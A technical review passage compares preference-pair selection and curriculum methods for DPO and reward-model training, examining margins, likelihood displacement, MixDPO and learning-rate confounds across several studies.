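Qi and colleagues report that their subset beat full-data training in over 67.5% of cases, but their tables don't match this figure. For reward models, the subset won 11 of 20 comparisons (55%), counting the four RewardBench categories and the total for each dataset. Adding the eight DPO comparisons gives 18 of 28, or 64%.

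The results differed by category. On difficult chat, the subset beat a random tenth on every dataset, by as much as 13.6 points on Skywork. On reasoning, it did worse than a random tenth on three of the four datasets, and on Skywork it scored 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the whole dataset. This may be because low-margin reasoning pairs include more wrong labels, or more problems that are too hard for a 2-billion-parameter model.

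### Small margins and negative margins

Qi and colleagues give two reasons for preferring small margins. Pairs with small margins produce larger gradients than pairs with large positive ones, and they are also the pairs about which the model is most uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of p = σ(m), the probability given to the labelled order:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Margin m | Gradient weight σ(−m) | Uncertainty H, in bits |
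|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The two reasons agree only for margins of zero or more. Below zero, the gradient weight keeps rising while uncertainty falls, because the model gives the opposite label a rising probability. Qi and colleagues state that the weight peaks at zero, but then note that it approaches 1 for large negative margins. They exclude those margins as undesirable signs of an inverted preference and limit their conclusion to "well-aligned" data, where no margin is negative.

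However, their selection rule doesn't set them aside. It ranks pairs by signed margin, lowest first, so a pair at −4 comes before one at 0. If the scoring model contradicts more than 10% of a dataset's labels, the selected tenth consists entirely of contradicted pairs and excludes the uncertain pairs near zero.

More than 10% of pairs could quite plausibly have negative DPO margins. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular preference datasets, a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. The share of negative DPO margins could be different, since Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a reward model's margins and those of a DPO-trained model. Qi and colleagues describe their selected pairs by length and by overlap with other methods, but don't report how many had negative margins.

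An experiment on subset size gives some indirect evidence. On SHP, a reward model trained on the lowest 5% of pairs reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for a random 10%. Training on the lowest 10% raised accuracy to 70.6%, and the lowest 15% gave the best result, 71.1%. Too little data probably doesn't explain the poor result at 5%, because that subset still has about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that reached 73.3%. Perhaps the lowest 5% contained many wrong labels and the next 5% was much more useful. Training on the next 5% alone would test this.

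Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, examined the difference between signed and absolute margins more directly. They wanted pairs in which a reward model sees a large difference between the responses and the language model does not yet see one. Write r for the reward model's gap between the chosen and rejected responses and m for the language model's margin. Two possible scores are

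signed score = r − m

absolute score = |r| − |m|

In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer, with r = 6.2, while the language model favoured the correct one, with m = −5.5. The signed score is 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabelled pair would be among the first selected. The absolute score is 0.7, which is below average. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 check the top 10% of pairs under each score, it agreed with noticeably more of the labels in the pairs selected by the absolute score.

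They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on the 40% of pairs with the highest absolute scores. This raised length-controlled win rates by 2.5 and 6.2 points, respectively, compared with training on a random 40%. Selecting the pairs with the smallest |m|, without using the reward gap, also helped. They computed m from average log-probabilities per token, as in SimPO, because DPO margins are all zero before training. Small margins can therefore mark useful pairs, at least if the selection rule excludes pairs that the model strongly contradicts.

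A drawback of the absolute score is that it also gives low priority to correctly labelled pairs that the model gets badly wrong, and the model may learn the most from these. Huang and colleagues prove that always choosing the pair furthest from its target can more than halve the number of training steps, but the proof assumes that the true rewards are known. If some labels are wrong, the pair furthest from its apparent target may be one the model should not fit.

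### Comparing the two opposed rules

Selective DPO keeps the pairs with the highest margins, and Qi and colleagues keep those with the lowest. Both report success when training with DPO on UltraFeedback and evaluating on AlpacaEval 2. They trained on different subsets, so the conflict is between their explanations rather than directly between their results. If the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity and harm it, as Gao and colleagues argue, training on the hardest tenth alone should be worse than training on a random tenth.

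| | Selective DPO | Lowest-margin selection |
|---|---|---|
| Model that scores the pairs | Six copies of the model to be trained, each aligned on half of the dataset | One model aligned beforehand |
| Share kept | Easiest 50% of UltraFeedback | Hardest 10% |
| Datasets | UltraFeedback; Argilla in exploratory runs | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow |
| Length normalisation | None | None |
| Task | DPO | DPO and reward modelling |
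| Starting models for DPO | Four models fine-tuned on UltraChat | One model fine-tuned for Tülu 3 |
| Benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, RewardBench |

Length normalisation can be ruled out because neither main method divides margins by response length. When Qi and colleagues tried it on Skywork, reward-model accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2%. Training on the longest tenth of pairs gave 73.0%, so length alone could explain only about a quarter of their gain over random selection.

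Dataset curation can't explain the disagreement on UltraFeedback, because both groups used that dataset. Curation doesn't predict the other results well either. The lowest-margin tenth of pairs had its largest length-controlled lead over a random tenth on SHP, the dataset for which Pan and colleagues' software gave the highest noise estimate. If curation explained the results, one would expect hard pairs to be most useful in clean data.

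The difference in scoring models is a more plausible explanation. Gao and colleagues train their scoring models on the dataset itself, so a high loss means that a pair conflicts with what the model learned from the other half of the data. A negative margin under a model aligned on other data may instead mean that the model's scores and the dataset's labels reflect different criteria. For example, if the dataset consistently labels shorter answers as chosen and the scoring model gives longer ones higher scores, the lowest-margin tenth will contain many short chosen responses. Training on those pairs would teach a preference consistent with the rest of the dataset.

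Qi and colleagues argue that the choice of scoring model matters little. On Skywork, reward models trained on pairs selected using scores from Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Tülu 3 models reached accuracies of 74.9% to 75.9%. They infer that pairs that are difficult for one model are difficult for all, but similar accuracies don't show that the three selections contained the same pairs. All three scoring models had already been aligned, so the experiment didn't include the kind of model that Gao and colleagues use.

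The effect may also depend on the starting model. Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 "low-gap" pairs, whose two responses had similar overlap with the prompt. Compared with random pairs, this selection changed the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B after basic fine-tuning by +1.6 and −0.5 points on two datasets. It raised the win rate of the more thoroughly trained Instruct version by 5.5 and 3.4 points. A model that has already learned the obvious preferences may benefit more from close comparisons. However, low-gap pairs are not the same as pairs with low DPO margins, so these results only suggest what to test with low-margin pairs.

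Deng and colleagues ran the closest existing test of the conflict. They trained separately on pairs with the most negative margins and on pairs with margins near zero, and the most negative pairs did far more damage. This counts against ranking by signed margin. But those pairs came from the extreme end of the ranking, the scoring model had been trained on the same dataset, and the model they trained was smaller than the one Qi and colleagues used for DPO.

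To settle the conflict, researchers could score UltraFeedback with both kinds of scoring model and divide each ranking into equal groups, including one with the most negative margins and one with the margins closest to zero. They would then train both kinds of starting model on each group and on random pairs, using several seeds and tuning the learning rate for each group. If training on the most negative group did harm only when the scoring model had been trained on the dataset, the difference in scoring would explain the conflict. If it harmed only the UltraChat models, the starting model would explain it. If it always did harm while training on the group near zero helped, the success of the lowest-margin tenth would have come from its less negative pairs. People would also need to relabel a sample from each group, since win rates alone can't show whether the labels are wrong.

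### Pairs with similar ratings

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take a position between deleting hard pairs and training only on them. They measure a pair's difficulty by its rating gap, the difference between the scores a language model judge gave the two responses. The ratings come with the dataset, so this requires no additional scoring model.

A small rating gap identifies near-ties. In one UltraFeedback example, the prompt asks for a creative replacement for the word "INSERT" in a sentence about a brainstorming session. Both responses choose "INFUSE" and differ only in whether the ideas go "into" or "to" the session, and both are rated 8. By contrast, an overly hard pair could have a large gap, as could a pair with a reversed label if the judge confidently preferred the worse response.

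Pang and colleagues first divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gap shrank. With smaller gaps, the training loss also stayed higher and the margins grew more slowly, as expected when the labels have less of a pattern to learn.

They also trained on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. For Llama, the length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to between 2.7% and 2.9%, depending on whether both responses were good or both were bad. For Mistral, it rose from 2.4% to between 3.3% and 4.2%. Exact ties thus neither helped nor hurt the models much.

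### Likelihood displacement

Pang and colleagues suggest that near-ties hurt DPO through likelihood displacement, in which the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response fall. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. If both log-probabilities start at −50, and training lowers the chosen response to −60 and the rejected one to −90, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × (−10 + 40) = 3. The loss is then only 0.05, even though the model has become e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely to produce the chosen response.

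The gradients show when this happens. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step on the pair moves the weights in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, so, apart from a shared positive factor, the changes are

change in log π(y⁺) = g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻

change in log π(y⁻) = g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻

If g⁺·g⁺ = 4, g⁺·g⁻ = 5 and g⁻·g⁻ = 9, the chosen response's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −4. Both responses become less likely, but the margin still improves. Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, which makes g⁺·g⁻ large, so the update does little to make the chosen response more likely.

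Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, any probability the pair loses goes to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) finds that these can mean the opposite of the preferred one. For example, if a pair contains two differently worded refusals of a dangerous request, training could lower the probability of both and make the model more likely to comply. The paper introduces the CHES score, which uses the model's internal representations of two responses to measure how similar they are. In its experiments, filtering out pairs with a high length-normalised CHES score prevented this failure.

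Displacement also occurs in pairs that aren't near-ties. When Deng and colleagues trained on pairs with large margins and a small β, the log-probabilities of both responses fell sharply. It is unclear whether displacement explains the harm that Pang and colleagues observed, because we can't tell from the loss, accuracy and margins they report for their three groups whether the chosen responses became less likely.

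Their tests of remedies also fit the displacement explanation poorly. On Llama-3-8B, ordinary DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 9.4%. Three losses designed to prevent displacement scored between 4.2% and 4.6%. Removing pairs by CHES score gave a win rate of 8.1% when they kept 90% of the data and 6.2% when they kept half. If displacement were the main problem, at least one of these methods should have helped, unless poor training settings hid the benefit.

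The results for reward models raise a further doubt. A reward model outputs scores and doesn't generate responses, so it can't suffer from displacement, and hard pairs should be safer for reward modelling than for DPO. Yet when Qi and colleagues trained on only the lowest-margin tenth of their data, the results compared better with those from the whole dataset under DPO than under reward modelling. They attribute this to their difficulty score, which is computed from DPO margins and so matches DPO training more closely.

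### Supervised training on the near-ties

MixDPO, the method that Pang and colleagues propose, runs DPO on the pairs with larger rating gaps, from the largest gap to the smallest. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs, which minimises

−(1/T) · log π(y⁺)

where T is the number of tokens in the chosen response. This raises the chosen response's probability and ignores the rejected one. For two good names for a kitten, for example, the model can learn from one good answer without learning that the other is worse. On UltraFeedback, the supervised stage uses the 7,387 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5.

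The table compares MixDPO with Selective DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 results are length-controlled first and then raw.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4 / 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 8.9 / 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4 / 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1 / 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
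| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 3.9 / 5.5% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7 / 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO did better than Selective DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, it scored almost 4 points lower than Selective DPO with Llama and matched it with Mistral. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the two methods had the same raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but MixDPO's length-corrected win rate was 0.3 points higher.

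Pang and colleagues also compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Selective DPO scored 3.3% and DPO scored 19.5%. A gap this large looks more like the result of a failed training run than of leaving out hard pairs.

A comparison within MixDPO is more informative about the near-ties themselves. Pang and colleagues ran the same DPO stage on the easier pairs, then either continued DPO on the 7,387 near-ties, switched to supervised training on them, or stopped training. Compared with stopping, supervised training improved the length-controlled win rate but changed the raw win rate little. The near-ties evidently contained something useful, though it may have been examples of good answers rather than information about which of two answers is better.

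The benefit depended heavily on where they set the threshold.

| Rating gap below which training is supervised | Pairs affected | Length-controlled / raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4 / 36.7% |
| 1.0 | 18,653 | 6.5 / 25.5% |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8 / 2.6% |

At a threshold of 1.0, MixDPO was already worse than ordinary DPO after correcting for length. At 1.5, most of the improvement from preference training had disappeared. One explanation is that supervised training ignores useful preferences in pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5. Another is that a long supervised stage undoes the DPO stage before it. Supervised training on all the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, without DPO, lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to 0.3%, so the full set of chosen responses is not good data for supervised training.

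Pang and colleagues also tested the effect of ratings that put some pairs in the wrong stage. They used the hardest tenth of the pairs for DPO and the next-hardest tenth for supervised training. The length-controlled win rate dropped from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO. They present this as evidence of robustness because the result was still comparable with the baselines, but the swap removed the whole length-controlled gain over ordinary DPO.

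It is unclear whether the method would work if it used held-out loss to select the pairs for supervised training. Pang and colleagues report a positive correlation between rating gap and held-out loss and take it as a sign that the two measures agree. Taken literally, that correlation means pairs with larger gaps have higher losses, which is the opposite of agreement, so they may have reversed one of the scales. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps were no substitute for held-out loss. The difference between the two measures matters for mislabelled pairs, because supervised training on one with a high loss would teach the model to produce the worse response.

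## Experiments that change the order of training

Pang and colleagues' MixDPO and Selective DPO both train on easier pairs before harder ones, but Gao and colleagues found that leaving out the hardest pairs mattered more than sorting the rest. Some of those hardest pairs teach skills that the easy ones don't, so a developer may want to keep them. As a compromise, a curriculum keeps the hard pairs in the dataset but uses them late in training.

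To order training by difficulty, a developer has to choose a difficulty score, a number of stages, whether to replace the starting model between stages, and how much training the hardest pairs receive. The score determines which pairs come last. Sorting by held-out loss puts reversed and overly hard pairs near the end, whereas sorting by a judge's rating gap puts near-ties there.

### What replacing the starting model does

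Replacing the starting model with the current one resets every margin to zero, so losses measured in different stages are not comparable.

Replacement also weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. Under perfect training, the first stage multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β), apart from the constant Z. If the second stage starts from the result and its pairs reflect the same rewards, it multiplies by the same factor again. After K stages the model is

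π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(K·r(y)/β) / Z

Ideally, K stages at β would reach the same model as a single stage at β/K, so three stages at β = 0.1 would match one stage at β = 0.033. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but a comparison between a staged curriculum and ordinary DPO may still partly compare two values of β.

### The first curricula, from 2024

Pattnaik and colleagues introduced Curri-DPO in *Enhancing Alignment Using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (2024). Later studies use it mostly as a baseline. As Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe it in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the method needs four responses to each prompt, which people or a model such as GPT-4 rank from R₁ (best) to R₄ (worst). Training then has three stages:

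1. R₁ against R₄, usually the largest difference in quality
2. R₁ against R₃
3. R₁ against R₂, usually the smallest difference

Within a stage the pairs come in random order. The model at the end of each stage becomes the starting model for the next.

This method ranks pairs by difficulty only within each prompt. Suppose the responses to one prompt have ratings of 9, 8.5, 8 and 7.5, and those to another have ratings of 9, 5, 4 and 2. The first prompt's "easy" pair has a gap of 1.5, while the second prompt's "hard" pair has a gap of 4. So the final stage will include some obvious comparisons, and the first stage will include some near-ties. The method also uses three pairs per prompt, whereas UltraFeedback-binarized has one, so a fair test of the order would have to compare it with training on all three pairs in random order.

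Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to image generators in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and a consistency model learns to reach the same image from any point along the way. A reward model ranks a set of images for each text prompt. Training begins with pairs far apart in this ranking and moves on to pairs closer together. DPO needs log-probabilities, which the version for diffusion models replaces with squared errors, as the follow-up paper *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) explains.

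Here the same reward model determines both the preferences and the training order. A pair comes late only if the reward model gives the two images similar scores. If it scores the worse image much higher, the generator trains on that mistake early.

### Scoring the prompt and the pair separately

A pair can also be hard because of its prompt, even when one response is clearly better. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore give every pair two scores. To score the prompt, they sample ten responses from the model, compute the perplexity of each under a separate language model, and take the standard deviation. A prompt that allows many different kinds of answer gets a high score. On 500 prompts, this score correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of complexity. The second score is the absolute difference between the two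 responses' ratings.

They divide each score into thirds, giving a grid of nine cells, and train on one cell at a time. The best fixed path on UltraFeedback moves diagonally from simple prompts with clear preferences to complex prompts with close ones. Each stage also includes some pairs from the previous cell to make the transition more gradual. Every 100 steps, the method checks how far the model has moved from its starting model, and replaces the starting model if the distance exceeds a threshold. A run of about 3,000 steps could therefore include up to 30 replacements.

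Li and colleagues also ran a control that most curriculum studies lack. It keeps the nine stages, the smoothing and the rule for replacing the starting model, but assigns pairs to stages at random. The table gives averages over five seeds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback.

| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% | 28.6% |
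| Random stages | 8.08 | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Order by prompt score | 8.12 | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Order by rating gap | 8.28 | 38.5% | 32.1% |
| Order by both | 8.48 | 41.2% | 35.1% |

Random stages did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, so splitting the run into stages and replacing the starting model didn't help by themselves. Compared with random stages, ordering by rating gap added 4.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, and ordering by both scores added 7.3. Standard deviations were below one point, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain these gains. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human rankings, the same two orderings added 4.3 and 6.7 points over random stages for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model.

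Li and colleagues also used validation loss to choose the path during training, moving after each stage to the cell where the loss had fallen most. The resulting path was nearly the same diagonal, and the model scored 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2, within the seed-to-seed variation of the fixed path.

Li and colleagues' results are stronger than their theory. They split the variance of DPO's gradient into two parts. One comes from the gradient's direction, which they connect to complex prompts, and the other from its weight σ(−m), which they connect to close preferences. They argue that on close pairs the margin m fluctuates near zero and the weight swings between values near 0 and 1. But margins between −0.5 and 0.5 produce weights only between 0.38 and 0.62.

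Li and colleagues also tested the curriculum with 20% of the labels reversed at random. The MT-Bench grade fell by 0.47 for ordinary DPO and by 0.30 for the curriculum, a difference they attribute to "natural noise filtering". But the order can't have filtered out the reversed pairs, because the prompt score doesn't depend on the responses and swapping the labels doesn't change the absolute value of a rating gap. Reversed pairs were therefore about as common in the easiest cell as in the hardest. The curriculum may have been more robust for some other reason, and running the random stages on the same noisy data would help to identify it.

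### The learning rate as a hidden weight

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and most training runs lower it as they proceed. Putting hard pairs last then also gives them smaller steps. Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line from its initial value η₀ to zero over one epoch. After a fraction s of the steps it is η₀(1 − s), and its total over the whole run is η₀/2. The total over the last fraction f of the steps is

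η₀f²/2

so those steps carry a share f² of the total learning rate. The last 40% of steps carry only 16%, and the first 60% carry 84%. Per pair, the hardest 40% receive less than a third of the learning rate of the others (0.4 against 1.4 times the average). The last tenth of the run carries 1%, which is not far from deleting those pairs.

In a randomly ordered run, hard and easy pairs get the same learning rate on average. A curriculum could beat random order even if order itself had no effect, if the hardest pairs were harmful and the learning-rate schedule gave them less weight.

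This could account for some of the gains that Li and colleagues found. They raise the learning rate over the first 10% of steps and then lower it along a cosine curve, which falls closer to zero near the end than a straight line does. If one such schedule spans all nine stages and the stages are equally long, the first three get 54% of the total learning rate and the last three get 7%. The hardest cell has a ninth of the pairs but gets only about 0.3% of the total learning rate. The comparison with random stages doesn't control for this, because the last random stage contains pairs of mixed difficulty. The problem disappears if the schedule restarts at every stage, but Li and colleagues don't say whether it does.

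The curriculum's advantage over ordinary DPO was largest on test prompts from the hardest cell, at 12.8 points, compared with 4.2 in the easiest. This does not rule out the explanation above, because a model can improve on hard prompts without training much on hard pairs, especially if the two responses in those pairs are so close in quality that the model can learn little from them.

A constant learning rate would remove the confound. Researchers could also keep the falling schedule and add a run in random order that multiplies the loss on each pair by the relative learning rate that pair had in the curriculum. If this run matched the curriculum, the benefit would have come from this weighting of the pairs. If the curriculum still did better, the order itself would matter.

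### A curriculum for safety training

Kumar and colleagues isolate the effect of order more cleanly, in models trained to refuse harmful requests. They started with 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF and used GPT-4o-mini to keep only those with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe.

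These figures are not rates of reversed labels, because an annotator can correctly label the less harmful of two harmful responses as safer, or prefer the more helpful of two safe ones. But such labels are a poor guide for a model that should learn to refuse. Few reversed pairs should remain after the filtering, so any benefit of putting hard pairs late is unlikely to come mainly from postponing wrong labels.

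The difficulty score compares the model's own answer to a prompt with the two responses in the pair. Each text becomes a vector e that represents its meaning, and the score is

cos(e_own, e_chosen) − cos(e_own, e_rejected)

A high score means that the model already answers much like the safe response, so the pair counts as easy. Kumar and colleagues compared five ways of training on the same pairs:

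- ordinary DPO, in random order
- Sequential, which sorts the pairs from easy to hard and changes nothing else
- Square-root competence, which draws pairs at random from a pool that starts with the easiest and grows
- Curri-DPO, with three stages of increasing difficulty and a new starting model for each
- Staged-Competence, their own method, which has the same three stages and starting models as Curri-DPO but uses a growing pool within each stage

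All five take the same number of training steps, except that Staged-Competence takes fewer on the Yi model. The models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and other developers had removed their built-in refusals. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three seeds.

| Method | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Yi-1.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
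| Sequential | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Square-root competence | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

Ordinary DPO and Sequential were compared using the same pairs, number of steps and starting model. Sorting reduced harmful answers by 4.2 points on average. The improvement is clear for Llama and Yi, but for Qwen it is smaller than the variation between seeds. The benefit appeared only on new kinds of request, and sorting hardly changed how often the models correctly ranked held-out pairs from the same dataset (for Llama, 88.9% without sorting and 88.6% with it).

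Kumar and colleagues list a peak learning rate but no schedule. The confound would be mild in the Sequential run if it repeats the sorted order in each of its five epochs. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over all five, the last 40% of each epoch would account for 35% of the total learning rate, compared with 16% in a single pass. In a three-stage run with the same linear fall spread across all the stages, the hardest third of the pairs would receive only 11%.

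The growing pool gives hard pairs less weight whatever the learning rate. At step t of T, the pool contains roughly the easiest √(t/T) of the pairs. Half of them are available after a quarter of the run, and all of them only at the end. A pair at rank d, where 0 is the easiest and 1 the hardest, enters when t/T = d². From then on, the chance of drawing it is inversely proportional to the size of the pool. Adding up these chances over the rest of the run gives

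expected draws, relative to the average = 2(1 − d)

Square-root competence draws the easiest pairs about twice as often as average and the hardest almost never, with the hardest fifth making up only 4% of all draws. It therefore comes close to filtering out the hardest pairs as well as ordering the data, and either effect could explain its large advantage over Sequential (5.4 points). Drawing pairs with the same frequencies but in random order throughout the run would separate the two effects.

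Staged-Competence did better still, which filtering doesn't easily explain, because the method spends a third of its steps on the hardest third of the pairs. Square-root competence spends only a ninth of its draws on them. Replacing the starting model may have helped. On test pairs, Staged-Competence's average gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses was about 2.5 times that of ordinary DPO, not far from the threefold change that three ideal stages would produce. But Curri-DPO also replaced the starting model, and on average it did no better than Sequential. Kumar and colleagues didn't combine randomly filled stages with new starting models, or run ordinary DPO with a lower β, so it's unclear how much replacement contributed.

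The full method, Staged-Competence, also produced fewer harmful answers than ordinary DPO on noisier data. Kumar and colleagues built a set of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, on which the trained models ranked only 61% to 63% of test pairs correctly. Harmful answers fell from 58.5% with DPO to 23.2% with Staged-Competence for Qwen, and from 72.2% to 65.6% for Llama. These were single runs, and they didn't include Sequential, so they don't show how much the order contributed.

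### When training on hard examples helps with easy ones

An easy-to-hard run ends on hard examples alone. The effect on the finished model depends on whether learning from them also helps with the easier ones. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, measured this for supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, using Sudoku puzzles, synthetic arithmetic problems (iGSM) and programming exercises (KodCode). They did not study preference pairs, but the underlying calculation applies to any training loss.

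Let gᵢ be the gradient of the average loss on examples at difficulty level i. A small step of size η on level j changes the loss on level i by about −η⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩. This is the same inner product that Zhang and colleagues used for the influence of a preference pair, now applied to whole groups of examples. Dividing by the effect of training on level i directly gives what Ding and Ye call relative transfer:

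relative transfer from j to i = ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / ⟨gᵢ, gᵢ⟩

A value of 1 means that a step on level j helps level i as much as a step on level i would. A negative value means that the two levels conflict.

Ding and Ye compared three fixed schedules on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model. In the mixed schedule, half the examples at each stage followed the curriculum and the other half came at random from all levels. The learning rate was constant, so the order didn't change the weight of the hard examples.

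| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| KodCode | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Training in easy-to-hard order gave the best result only on Sudoku. There, relative transfer from the hardest level to the easier ones was strong at the end of training, so the model kept improving on easy puzzles while training on hard ones. Transfer was much weaker on the other two tasks, and Ding and Ye think the model needed to keep training on easier examples there.

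The Sudoku result is the most reliable of the three because its test had 1,000 puzzles. The other tests had 200 problems each, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points for each score. The differences between schedules on iGSM and KodCode could therefore be due to chance. The match between transfer and the best schedule is also tentative because it is based on only three tasks.

Ding and Ye tested the hypothesis further by choosing examples according to transfer. Every 25 steps, they estimated transfer from eight examples per level and trained more on the levels that benefited least from training on the current one. This method reached 23.1% on Sudoku, 42.8% on iGSM and 61.9% on KodCode. It beat every fixed schedule, though by only 1.2 points on KodCode.

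For preference pairs, the calculation suggests that the effect of a curriculum depends on why its last pairs are hard. Correctly labelled pairs that need more of the same skills as the easy ones should have positive transfer, as in Sudoku. Transfer should be close to zero for near-ties and negative for reversed pairs, as with the influence of single pairs. Ending the run on mostly reversed pairs would therefore undo some of what the model had learned. This would fit the drop in performance that Gao and colleagues saw when sorted runs reached the difficult pairs. It might also help explain why Kumar and colleagues, who had filtered their data first, saw a benefit from sorting.

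### Starting with the hardest

If hard examples help with easy ones, it might be better to begin with the hard ones. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a hard-to-easy order, but for training objectives instead of pairs. They score each response on 15 qualities, such as creativity, accuracy and helpfulness, and train the model by reinforcement learning. They first train on all 15 for 50 steps, and count an objective as hard if its score rises slowly or fluctuates a lot. The main run starts with the hardest objective and adds the others one at a time, once the scores for the current ones have settled or a time limit has passed.

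For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, adding this order to the rest of the method raised the average over 16 benchmarks from 42.2 to 44.8. Each figure comes from a single run, and Tong and colleagues leave tests of random and reversed orders under the same method to future work. The method keeps each objective active once it has been added, so the order also determines how much training each one gets. If the 15 stages were equally long, the hardest objective would be active for the whole run and the easiest for only a fifteenth of it. The gain could therefore come from training longer on the hard objectives rather than from training on them first.

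The same problem would affect a hard-first test on preference pairs. With a learning rate that falls linearly to zero over one epoch, the hardest 40% of pairs would receive 64% of the total learning rate if they came first and 16% if they came last. If hard-first order then did worse, the cause could be either that the model trained on the hardest pairs early or that those pairs had four times the weight.
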